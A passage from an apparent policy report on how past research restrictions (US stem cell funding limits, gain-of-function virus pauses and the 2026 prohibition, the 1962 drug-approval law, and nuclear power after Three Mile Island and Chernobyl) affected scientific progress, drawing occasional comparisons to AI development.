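The drop in 2001 began before the policy could have had much effect. The policy did not exist until August of that year, and a project in this field usually takes six months to a year to reach publication, so most of that year's papers must have come from work begun earlier. Furman and colleagues attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the presidential election, and they acknowledge that uncertainty, rather than the policy, may have discouraged some of the later work too. A scientist who must commit a laboratory to a subject for several years may avoid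 one that the government could soon restrict. Clear rules that researchers dislike could therefore slow them less than a long argument over what the rules will be.

The result holds up reasonably well when the economists change the comparison group. They found a similar decline and recovery when they used papers from the same journal issues instead of papers on RNA interference. When they used research on adult and animal stem cells, the gap appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor control group because scientists who gave up work on human embryonic cells could easily move into it. For the same reason, the comparison is useful evidence that scientists did move.

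The estimate compares the United States with other countries, so it doesn't show how much of the missing work moved abroad and how much was lost to the whole field. This limitation matters more for a comparison with AI. Citations also miss entirely new approaches that did not build on the original papers.

### Who recovered, and with whose money

Researchers at the 25 leading American universities produced about 33% less than expected on average, but they recovered almost completely after 2003. Those at other American institutions produced about 46% less than expected on average and had recovered only partly by 2007. The difference probably reflects access to donors. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had received about $50 million in gifts by 2006, and awarded $15.6 million for research in 2009. Nationally, private money for embryonic stem cell research seems to have roughly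 matched federal money in the years after the decision, though Furman and colleagues could not find precise figures.

Foreign partners also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign co-authors fell below the expected level in 2001 but not afterwards, while papers with only American authors declined much more. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries allowed the creation of new cell lines and increased their support for the field. But their funding was small even compared with the restricted American programme, and before 2001 only a handful of laboratories anywhere knew how to isolate and maintain these cells, so Americans had few partners to choose from.

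State money contributed less to the recovery of American stem cell research than its publicity suggested. Several states, including California and Massachusetts, authorised funds in response to the federal limit, but the recovery began in 2004, and no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. Even in 2007, only a small fraction of the approved money had reached scientists.

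*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the policy had increased funding and research worldwide by provoking states, companies and philanthropists into action. The claim about funding is plausible, but the claim about research is hard to reconcile with the shortfall of 2001 to 2003, at least in the United States. New donors eventually replaced much of what the government withheld, but scientists first had to raise the money, build second laboratories and learn to keep the accounts separate.

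### Dangerous viruses: a voluntary halt and a funding pause

Gain-of-function research, in the broadest sense, gives an organism a new or stronger property. In policy debates, the term usually means research that could make a virus or other pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say this work helps the world prepare for pandemics, while critics fear that an accident or misuse of the results could start one.

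The dispute became public in late 2011 over two unpublished papers on a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first recommended that the journals leave out some details, but in March 2012 it supported full publication. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the episode showed that the United States had no general policy for research that might create a pandemic virus.

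In January 2012 the main researchers and their colleagues, 39 people in all, announced a 60-day pause. Like Berg and his colleagues, they chose the limits of the halt themselves, but unlike them, they were responding to a public argument that had already begun. The pause covered only work that could make one type of bird flu spread more easily among mammals. They extended it several times and ended it after a year, when they judged that some countries had met the conditions for safe research and others were close. In February 2013 NIH's parent department, the US Department of Health and Human Services, introduced its own rules for such projects. Officials above the funding agency had to review each proposal, which had to meet every criterion on a list. One criterion was that the virus could also evolve naturally, so that the findings might help against a future outbreak.

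The government's own halt followed a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014. None of the lapses involved a virus that scientists had modified to make it more dangerous, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories made mistakes. A group of scientists responded by calling for limits on the creation of potential pandemic pathogens. Another group, which included the leaders of the bird flu projects, replied that the research was safe and essential. On 17 October 2014 the White House suspended new funding for work that could make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more contagious. The lapses created a policy window of the kind Kingdon described, because they helped the advocates of a limit even though it would not have prevented the lapses.

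The pause stopped about twenty projects, and NIH later let roughly half of them continue. An agency head could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The health department replaced the pause with another, permanent review system in December 2017, more than three years after the pause began. The pause technically stayed in force for every other department because none set up its own review system.

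Officials reviewed only four proposals under the new system from 2017 to 2024. They approved two, both left over from the pause, after changes that reduced the risks or increased the benefits. They funded only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein reports that the small number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. In a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same place, and some may have misunderstood the definition, but if they did understand it, most of the relevant research escaped review.

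This makes the effect on frontier research hard to judge. Four reviewed proposals in seven years could mean that the rules deterred scientists from working on the subject, or that the rules hardly affected them. The count can't show which, because it leaves out projects that scientists never proposed.

### From review to prohibition in 2025 and 2026

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the issue. It began in Wuhan, China, where NIH had helped fund some of the work at a leading coronavirus research institute. Epstein calls the evidence on the virus's origin inconclusive. Many virologists believe it reached people through animals at a market, and NIH says the viruses in the project it funded were too different from it to have been the source.

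The definition of gain-of-function research then became a national dispute. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul said that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who directed NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that required special review under the 2017 policy. NIH had decided that the Wuhan project did not require that review.

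In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. In 2025 President Trump ordered a much stricter one, and research agencies suspended or reviewed projects that might count as dangerous. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025 will remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also halted some antibody research.

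The permanent rule, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. No one ever established a connection between the research and a particular harm, which suggests that a rule requires less proof of cause than it might seem. Suspicion was enough once a political party had adopted the issue and controlled the agencies that funded the research.

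The new policy differs from the older ones in several ways. It can apply to any biological agent instead of a list of pathogens. It rules out federal money for research in seven categories, and an independent government-wide body must review any project that might fall into one. It also bars money for research on "mirror life", hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Institutions must assess all their current and proposed life-science research, even work that no one had considered risky. Those that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026).

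Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long argued for tighter oversight, told the Chinese publication that the policy's wording could prove too lax in some cases and too strict in others. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy would discourage infectious disease research in general. Other specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) feared that it would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The tuberculosis projects support the concern that the policy is too broad, but it's too early to measure any lost research. The government gave agencies up to 120 days to publish detailed instructions and scheduled the policy to take effect in mid-November 2026.

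### Why some restrictions held and others leaked

A funding rule's power depends on how much scientists need the funder. NIH pays for so much American biomedical research that it can also influence university work it doesn't fund. The recombinant DNA guidelines apply to whole institutions rather than single grants, and the 2026 policy requires universities to monitor some research paid for by others. But funding rules don't reach private money that carries no federal conditions. The stem cell limit explicitly allowed privately funded research, and the virus policies leave it out because a president can't regulate it without authority from Congress. The 2026 policy acknowledges, in a passage that the law firm Jones Day (2026) quotes, that Congress would have to act before the government could stop the research at every American organisation.

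A voluntary halt is much easier when few laboratories do the research. In 2012, 39 people were able to stop a line of research because few others had the skills, viruses and secure facilities to continue it. They also met at the same conferences and read one another's papers, so a breach would have been hard to hide. The developers who paused some AI training in 2026 were also few, but they compete for customers as well as credit.

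Stem cell research was a small field, so a few rich donors could replace much of the missing federal money. The $50 million that Harvard had raised by 2006 was about twice what the federal government spent on the field in 2005. The same gifts would have made little difference in cancer research, on which NIH was spending $5.5 billion a year by 2008. An expensive field is therefore harder to rescue from a funding ban, unless it has investors who expect a profit.

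Scientists in the three fields also had different substitutes. A stem cell researcher could keep at least part of the work going by using animal or adult cells, finding a foreign partner or paying for a second laboratory. Recombinant DNA researchers needed substitutes less because they expected to resume the forbidden experiments within a year. The review criteria for dangerous viruses push researchers towards safer methods at little loss to their work, because officials can't approve a project if a safer method would answer the same question equally well.

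Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a restriction when the subject is exciting, other money is available and the researchers disagree with the reasons for the rule. Embryonic stem cell research met all three conditions, and the restriction weakened within a few years. Leading researchers wrote the reasons for the 1974 recombinant DNA halt themselves, so most of them did not want to get around it. Virologists were divided over the halt on their own research. Agreement among researchers may therefore matter as much as the penalty. The need for agreement may also explain why voluntary halts tend to be narrow, because a broader halt would lose the support of the people who have to observe it.

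Another weakness of the virus policies is how they define the forbidden work. Since 2013 the rules have mostly covered experiments that researchers could "reasonably anticipate" would produce a dangerous pathogen. Some scientists objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent a danger has to apply before the experiment produces it. Both points are fair, so the decision depends on someone's judgement, often that of the researcher or the agency that wants the project to proceed. The 2001 stem cell rule avoided this problem because it depended on the date a laboratory had created a cell line, which anyone could check. That made the limit easy to enforce, although the date was no guide to how valuable or objectionable a particular experiment was.

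## Drug approval after thalidomide

Drug companies face a different restriction from the biologists. They have long needed official approval before they can sell a new medicine. In October 1962 the United States made this rule much stricter, less than a year after doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to severe birth defects. The number of new drugs then fell by more than half, and economists have argued ever since about how much of the fall the law caused.

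### A stalled bill and a disaster abroad

A 1938 law already required companies to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. That law had also followed a disaster. In 1937 a company sold an anti-infective drug dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze, patients died, and Congress took up stalled reform bills. But the law did not require proof that a drug worked, and a company could start selling a drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days.

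Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high. FDA historian John Swann describes what followed in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Witnesses described huge markups, and a former company executive drew wide attention when he said that some products did not work. Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. Drug companies, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the White House did not support it.

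Thalidomide was on sale in more than 40 countries, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer in charge, thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research and sent the application back. In late 1961 a German paediatrician and an Australian gynaecologist independently linked the drug to babies born with stunted or missing arms or legs. Swann puts the worldwide total at 8,000 to 10,000 cases, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

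Most Americans heard nothing about this until July 1962, when Kefauver and his staff leaked to the *Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's refusal. In August President Kennedy warned that the drug might still be in people's medicine cabinets. More than 1,000 American doctors had received it for a nominal trial and given it to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. About 17 affected babies were born in the United States, about ten of them because of the trial. Congress passed a revised bill unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it eight days later, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

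The policy lag was about three months from the newspaper story, or a little under a year from the discovery in Germany. Congress could act this quickly because Kefauver had already spent three years on hearings and drafting. Parts of the law took far longer to carry out. It required the FDA to check whether drugs it had cleared since 1938 worked, and in 1984 the agency still had 167 products to decide on.

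The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with the harm. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and the FDA had kept it off the market with the powers it already had. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank critical of the agency, argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide eventually if the birth defects had not come to light. It cites two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped the drug. Nobody can test that claim, and Kelsey had already asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The new rules on trials were more relevant to the American cases, most of which came from the careless distribution of an experimental drug. Kefauver also lost much of what he had originally wanted. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that most of his measures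 to increase price competition were dropped before the bill passed.

### Which research the law covered

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* required companies to provide "substantial evidence" of a drug's effect from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. In practice this came to mean randomised trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the drug. The FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had not acted in time.

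The law also gave the FDA control over tests on people. Previously, companies could give unapproved drugs to any qualified investigator if the drugs were labelled as experimental. Under the new law, a company had to report its animal tests to the FDA before the first human trial. Doctors who took part had to supervise their patients and promise not to pass the drug on. They also had to obtain patients' consent, unless they judged this impractical or against the patient's interests. The FDA could stop a trial or order changes to it at any point.

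A chemist could still make a new molecule and test it on animals without federal permission. But the only way to find out whether a molecule cures people is to try it on people, so human trials are part of frontier research in medicine. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model thoroughly without releasing it.

### Peltzman's estimate

Economists usually measure progress in this field by new chemical entities, drugs that contain a single compound no one has sold before. This category includes almost all the important advances. Other new products mostly combine existing compounds or copy them under another brand name. The economist Sam Peltzman compiled averages for the United States, given here to the nearest whole number:

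| Years | New chemical entities a year | Other new drugs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

To find out how many would have appeared without the law, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, built a simple model of what companies want to sell. He assumed that they aim for a certain number of drug formulas, which rises with the size of the market they expect. Because development is costly to rush, they close only part of the gap each year:

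new drugs in a year = k × (formulas wanted − formulas already available)

Peltzman estimated the number of formulas companies wanted from prescriptions sold and spending on doctors about two years earlier, since a drug then took about that long to develop. Data for 1948 to 1962 gave a k of about two thirds, and the model explained 80% of the year-to-year variation. Using figures for the years after 1962, the model predicted 41 new chemical entities a year, but companies launched only 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

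He also estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. After subtracting the money the law saved them on useless drugs, he concluded that its net cost to them was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. This paper left out the law's effects on safety, so the figure does not cover all of the law's costs and benefits.

### How much of the fall the law caused

The number of new chemical entities had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the law. Peltzman's model accounts for that decline and predicts that the number would have recovered to over 40 for most of the 1960s. The estimated effect of the law depends heavily on this prediction, because the later average of 16 is about 60% below the predicted level of 41 but about 40% below 27. The model is a weak basis for an eight-year forecast because it uses only 15 yearly observations. However,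 Peltzman got a similar answer when he used differences between 42 types of drug instead of changes over time.

A more serious problem is that the model includes only demand. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, or advances in science may have made safety tests more expensive. Thalidomide itself may have made doctors and companies more cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Peltzman's method attributes any such effects to the law.

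Peltzman used several tests to check the objection that the law mostly removed drugs that did not work, in which case medicine lost little. If doctors had been buying useless drugs before 1962, sales should have dropped as the doctors learned from experience, but sales hardly changed. Hospitals, where expert committees chose many of the drugs, bought less of the new ones at first. But by the fourth year after launch, new drugs' share of hospital purchases had doubled to about 12%, close to the 14% share in ordinary pharmacies.

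The best evidence for the objection came from American Medical Association evaluations, which Peltzman used to class 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. So the law may have improved the average drug. But removing the same fifth from the 41 drugs a year that he predicted would have left 33, twice the actual number. The FDA's review of older drugs had found about 30% of products ineffective by 1984, though it covered all kinds of products and not just new compounds. Even a cut of that size would explain only about half of the gap between the predicted and actual numbers.

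### The comparison with Britain

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the American law from other causes. Thalidomide had harmed British children too, and British companies had access to the same science. Britain introduced safety reviews before sale in 1963 but required no formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. For each country, the economists divided the number of new drugs discovered and sold there by the industry's research spending about five years earlier.

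Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall came entirely from causes common to both countries, those causes would also account for a threefold fall in America, and the remaining twofold fall would be attributed to the American law. Regressions gave similar estimates, with the law raising the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

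Grabowski and colleagues consider this a minimum, with some reason. British companies also sold drugs in America and had to meet American rules, so the American law probably caused part of the British decline. But they had only two years of British data from before 1962, so the starting point is uncertain. A doubling of costs is a reasonable central estimate, though the effect could have been smaller. That estimate also implies that the law was not the only cause of the decline, contrary to Peltzman's claim.

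The other causes are hard to identify. The economist Martin Baily had tried to use the number of drugs launched in earlier years to measure how far companies had exhausted the available discoveries. His measure seemed to work on data up to 1969, but when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years, it no longer had a statistically significant effect.

### Whether approval can help research

Strict approval could also encourage research by making new drugs easier to sell. Marc Law of the University of Vermont points out that buyers often can't judge the quality of food and drugs, and that the market may not solve this problem. They might buy more if an agency they trusted had checked the product. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has developed this argument in his work on the FDA's reputation. Peltzman had raised the possibility in a footnote, noting that companies would launch more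 drugs if approval added more to a drug's value than it cost to obtain.

Drug companies launched fewer new drugs, so any such gain in the 1960s was probably smaller than the loss. The typical important new drug also sold no better than before, still accounting for about 0.1% of prescriptions. But these comparisons assume that trust would have stayed at its pre-thalidomide level without a new law. American doctors might instead have avoided new drugs, and launches might have fallen anyway. Britain provides some evidence against this, because its drug launches held up better without requiring proof of effectiveness. However, Britain had introduced official safety reviews, which may have been enough to reassure people.

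### Fewer launches, later launches and less discovery

There is strong evidence that the law reduced the number of drugs launched in the United States, but its exact share of the decline is uncertain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Together with the doubling of costs, this suggests that the law cut launches by roughly half.

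There is also good evidence that drugs reached American patients later. The FDA took about 7 months to approve a new drug before 1962 and 27 months from 1967 onwards. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell found a "drug lag" behind Britain that was much longer for heart drugs than for antibiotics, whose effect is probably easier to prove. A 1979 article in *Regulation* magazine reports that the United States approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. The gap had narrowed by 1979, partly because new managers at the FDA had cleared a backlog. American companies also began to launch more of their own discoveries in Britain first. This was a relocation of deployment, since the research had succeeded but American patients had to wait for the drugs.

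The evidence that the law reduced discovery research is much weaker. The industry's research spending kept rising after 1962, even after adjusting for inflation. Estimates by Grabowski and colleagues usually suggested that regulation reduced this spending, but they were often not statistically significant. Their comparison with Britain doesn't show whether discovery research fell, because it counts a discovery only once the drug goes on sale. It can't distinguish a promising molecule that a company shelved because trials were too expensive from one that nobody found.

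Lower expected profits may still have reduced drug discovery. In the 1950s about one in three drugs that entered human trials reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did. One estimate put the cost of developing a new drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. The economist David Schwartzman calculated that the return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs launched between 1966 and 1972. If he was right, companies had good reason to cut research, and Grabowski and colleagues thought much of the cut might not have happened yet.

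Congress and the FDA later sped up approval while keeping the requirement to prove effectiveness. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, credits these changes with helping to increase the number of approved products. More than half of the products used a faster route or a special status, such as the one for rare-disease drugs. The delays were therefore partly due to how officials ran the system. In 2020 the FDA shortened them further for vaccines, and *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, estimates that the net benefits were unprecedented.

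## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

After 1962, American drug companies knew roughly which tests a new medicine would have to pass, but companies that built nuclear power plants in the 1970s often had to meet safety rules that changed after construction had begun. American electricity companies had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. That accident, and a far worse one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, turned many people against nuclear power, and most democracies built few reactors in the decades that followed. Nuclear power is therefore a common example of a technology that a backlash stopped, though the earlier fall in American orders fits this explanation badly.

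### The size of the backlash

Opposition began well before 1979. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes protests against the Diablo Canyon plant in California and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, where activists learned enough engineering and law to identify each plant's faults. In November 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against starting a completed reactor.

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown of a reactor core at Three Mile Island. Little radiation escaped. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that the average dose to people in the area was less than they receive from natural sources in two days. But the accident closely fitted Birkland's definition of a focusing event. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, had opened two weeks earlier.

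The explosion and fire at Chernobyl released radioactive material for about nine days, and the wind carried it over much of Europe. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found little systematic polling from the time, but they cite a Finnish survey in which the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22% just after the accident and the negative share rose from 32% to 44%.

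The anger also changed votes. Sweden's Green Party entered parliament in 1988, and *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that people in areas with heavy fallout were more likely to vote for it, even after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power. Ukrainians held huge protests in 1989, but much of their anger was at Soviet rule. According to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, the movement faded after independence, when many people were short of food and the new country needed the electricity.

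### American orders before the accident

The last American order for a reactor came in 1978, and electricity companies later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) shows that about 40% of all the cancelled reactors were cancelled before 1979, and gives several reasons besides the accident for the collapse.

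Weak demand was probably the most important cause. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year since 1960, but growth slowed to around 3% after the oil crisis of 1973. Power companies usually want 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. They had 35% more in 1975, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984.

Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which made it very expensive to borrow for a project that would earn nothing for years. The industry had also caused some of its own problems by ordering larger reactors before it had learned much from the smaller ones, and by starting some construction with only a tenth of the design complete. A 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent producers, so investors increasingly bore the risk of cost overruns that customers had previously paid for.

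Poberejsky and Gex put more blame on the accident. They count 94 reactors under construction in March 1979, and companies never finished 42 of them. Companies had abandoned only three reactors during construction before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. A company needs a stronger reason to abandon a half-built plant than to drop a plan, so these figures give some support to their view. But the surplus of power stations and the high interest rates were also at their worst in those years.

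Poberejsky and Gex also compare the United States with a weighted mix of other countries that had built reactors at a similar pace before 1979. They estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today without the accident. The comparison can't separate the accident's effect from the effects of anything else that happened to the United States at the time, and 200 looks much too high given the surplus alone.

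Orders collapsed before the accident, so it didn't start the decline, but an earlier backlash may have contributed. In 1971, a citizens' group in Maryland won a lawsuit that forced the federal regulator to examine the environmental effects of each new plant, and licensing slowed sharply for more than a year. Hultman and Koomey (2013) accept that fears about safety turned people against new plants, but think the economic obstacles were substantial even without those fears.

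### How a new rule raises the cost of a half-built plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, sent plant owners new requirements within months of the Three Mile Island accident. It published its full plan of changes in May 1980, about fourteen months after the meltdown. The policy lag was short, but plants took many years to build at the time, so the changes affected dozens of unfinished projects.

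A new rule issued before construction starts only requires changes to the drawings, but one issued later may force workers to remove pipes, cables or concrete that met the old standard. Engineers then have to revise the design, and changing one system can force changes to those around it. Other crews wait, often on full pay, and inspectors have to approve the work again. Meanwhile the owner pays interest on everything it has already spent.

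Suppose a company building a nuclear plant spends $300 million at the end of each year for six years and pays 12% interest (invented figures). Construction costs $1.8 billion, and the total with interest is about $2.4 billion when the plant is complete. If a new rule keeps the plant closed for three more years, the total reaches $3.4 billion even if the modifications the rule requires cost nothing.

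Construction times fit this explanation. The quickest American plants begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build, but plants begun in 1973 and 1974 took much longer. Koomey and Hultman suggest that these plants may have been just far enough along by 1980 to be most affected by the new rules, whereas later plants were easier to modify. In an extreme case, the second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee opened in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

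Rules also slowed the work on site. After Three Mile Island, companies had to document how they placed concrete and tested steel, and the NRC stationed inspectors at plants. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) measured how much steel and concrete workers installed per hour. This rate fell five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in construction generally, and it dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980. Poor management also slowed the work. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, and over a quarter of that lost time was due to missing tools and materials.

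### What the cost studies disagree about

Economists and engineers agree that American nuclear plants became far more expensive. *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) studied 99 reactors and warned that cost forecasts for new plants were often well below the historical norm. The main dispute is whether costs tend to rise wherever countries build reactors or whether American politics and regulation made the United States unusual.

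Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that construction costs rose much less outside the United States and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study emphasises South Korea, where costs fell continuously and a single company designs, builds and runs all the plants. In *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus blames the delays after Three Mile Island for the enormous cost increases at American plants then under construction, which made up about a third of the country's reactors.

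Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if plants were built in one night. In the invented example above, the three-year delay would not change the overnight cost. They calculate that the French figures leave out about €33 billion, mostly interest, of a €106 billion total. They also point out that costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country in the study. South Korea was the exception, but its figures came from its own nuclear company, and nobody had independently checked them.

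The critics are right to count interest, especially when measuring the effects of a backlash, because one of the main effects is delay, which adds interest. The dispute matters less for estimating the accident's effect, because both sides agree that Three Mile Island raised American costs. Costs also rose in France without a comparable accident, so the accident can't explain the whole American increase.

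Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to measure the causes of rising costs directly by dividing the cost of a standard American plant into 61 parts and comparing 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase. A 1988 government cost database attributed these costs to new safety rules, constant redesign, repeated work and low morale, but gave no figure for each cause.

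The cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The study attributes about 30% of the increase to direct interference from safety checks, about another 30% to research and design changes, and most of the rest to a decline in on-site performance that no rule directly caused.

The 30% figure applies to a building whose direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. About 80% of the increase came after 1987, when a new design required a much thicker steel shell. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted the new documentation rules under research and design, so the full effect of regulation was probably larger. But some of the rules would have been necessary even without public anger, because the accident had exposed real faults.

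*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) provides more direct evidence on local opposition by comparing American states. Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental attitudes and policies, but coal plants did not. Many environmentalists at the time preferred coal to nuclear power, so the difference suggests that opposition raised costs, though these states may have differed in other ways that affected nuclear construction.

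### Chernobyl and later construction

Makarin and colleagues compared the yearly growth in each country's number of operating reactors before and after 1986, across the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. They adjusted for lasting differences between countries and, in some versions of the analysis, for income or each country's own long-term trend.

Growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year per country in the 15 countries that were firmly democratic in 1985, and by at most 0.3 in the other 19. A later summary of the research, in the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), adds that the disaster received more news coverage in democracies.

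Reason's *Nuclear Power Saves Lives* (2025) reports a research estimate that the panic after Chernobyl prevented nearly 400 plants. This is hard to accept because it assumes that the earlier growth would have continued. The timing is also a serious problem. Poberejsky and Gex calculate that an average reactor takes about seven and a half years from the start of construction to commercial operation, so an average reactor that opened in 1987 had been under construction since about 1980 and was ordered even earlier. The sudden drop in reactor openings after 1986 therefore mostly reflects decisions that companies made before the accident. In the United States, the NRC had issued no construction permits since 1979, so few reactors were left to finish.

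The evidence on how Chernobyl affected politics is stronger. Makarin and colleagues matched donations from fossil fuel companies with about 37,000 votes by members of the US Congress on nuclear bills. Larger donations were associated with fewer pro-nuclear votes only after the accident, and mainly on closely contested bills. Newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising also began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other papers did. In Britain, MPs backed by mining unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power. Companies may have given more to politicians who had already changed their minds, but the pattern is consistent with competing industries having helped to prolong the backlash.

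Chernobyl probably had its largest effect in western Europe, where some countries still had active nuclear programmes. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, about a year and a half after the accident, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies elsewhere kept old reactors running past their planned retirement because they had built so few new ones. Older reactors have more accidents, so the backlash may have prolonged some of the risk people were reacting to.

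### Research on new kinds of reactor

For most of this period, frontier research in nuclear power meant work on new types of reactor, above all the breeder. An ordinary reactor gets most of its energy from a form of uranium that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. A breeder turns the common form into plutonium, which is also a fuel, and can produce more fuel than it consumes. Breeders looked necessary in the early 1970s. The American government talked of a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, and the price of uranium rose sixfold during the decade.

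The fall in orders removed much of the reason for research on breeder reactors. Breeders save uranium but cost more to build than ordinary reactors, and uranium became cheap again once there were fewer reactors to supply. Research budgets also suffered from the loss of expected sales. The backlash was only partly responsible, since most of the early cancellations had other causes.

Four projects show how much the causes varied. The last column is a judgement, because no study has measured these shares.

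| Project | How it ended | Main reasons | Role of the backlash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River, United States | Congress stopped its funding in 1983 | Cost, cheap uranium, fear of nuclear weapons | Small |
| Kalkar, West Germany | Complete in 1985, abandoned in 1991 without ever starting | The state government's refusal of a licence, rising costs | Large |
| Integral Fast Reactor, United States | Congress stopped its funding in 1994 | No buyers for new reactors, budget cuts, fear of nuclear weapons | Moderate, mostly indirect |
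| Superphénix, France | The government announced its closure in 1997 | Breakdowns, high costs, Greens in the governing coalition | Moderate |

President Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. India had tested a nuclear explosive in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor, and Carter feared that a trade in plutonium fuel would help other countries do the same. Congress kept funding the project for six more years, while its estimated cost rose several times over, to more than $3 billion. Environmental groups campaigned against it, but they won only after conservatives who objected to the expense joined them.

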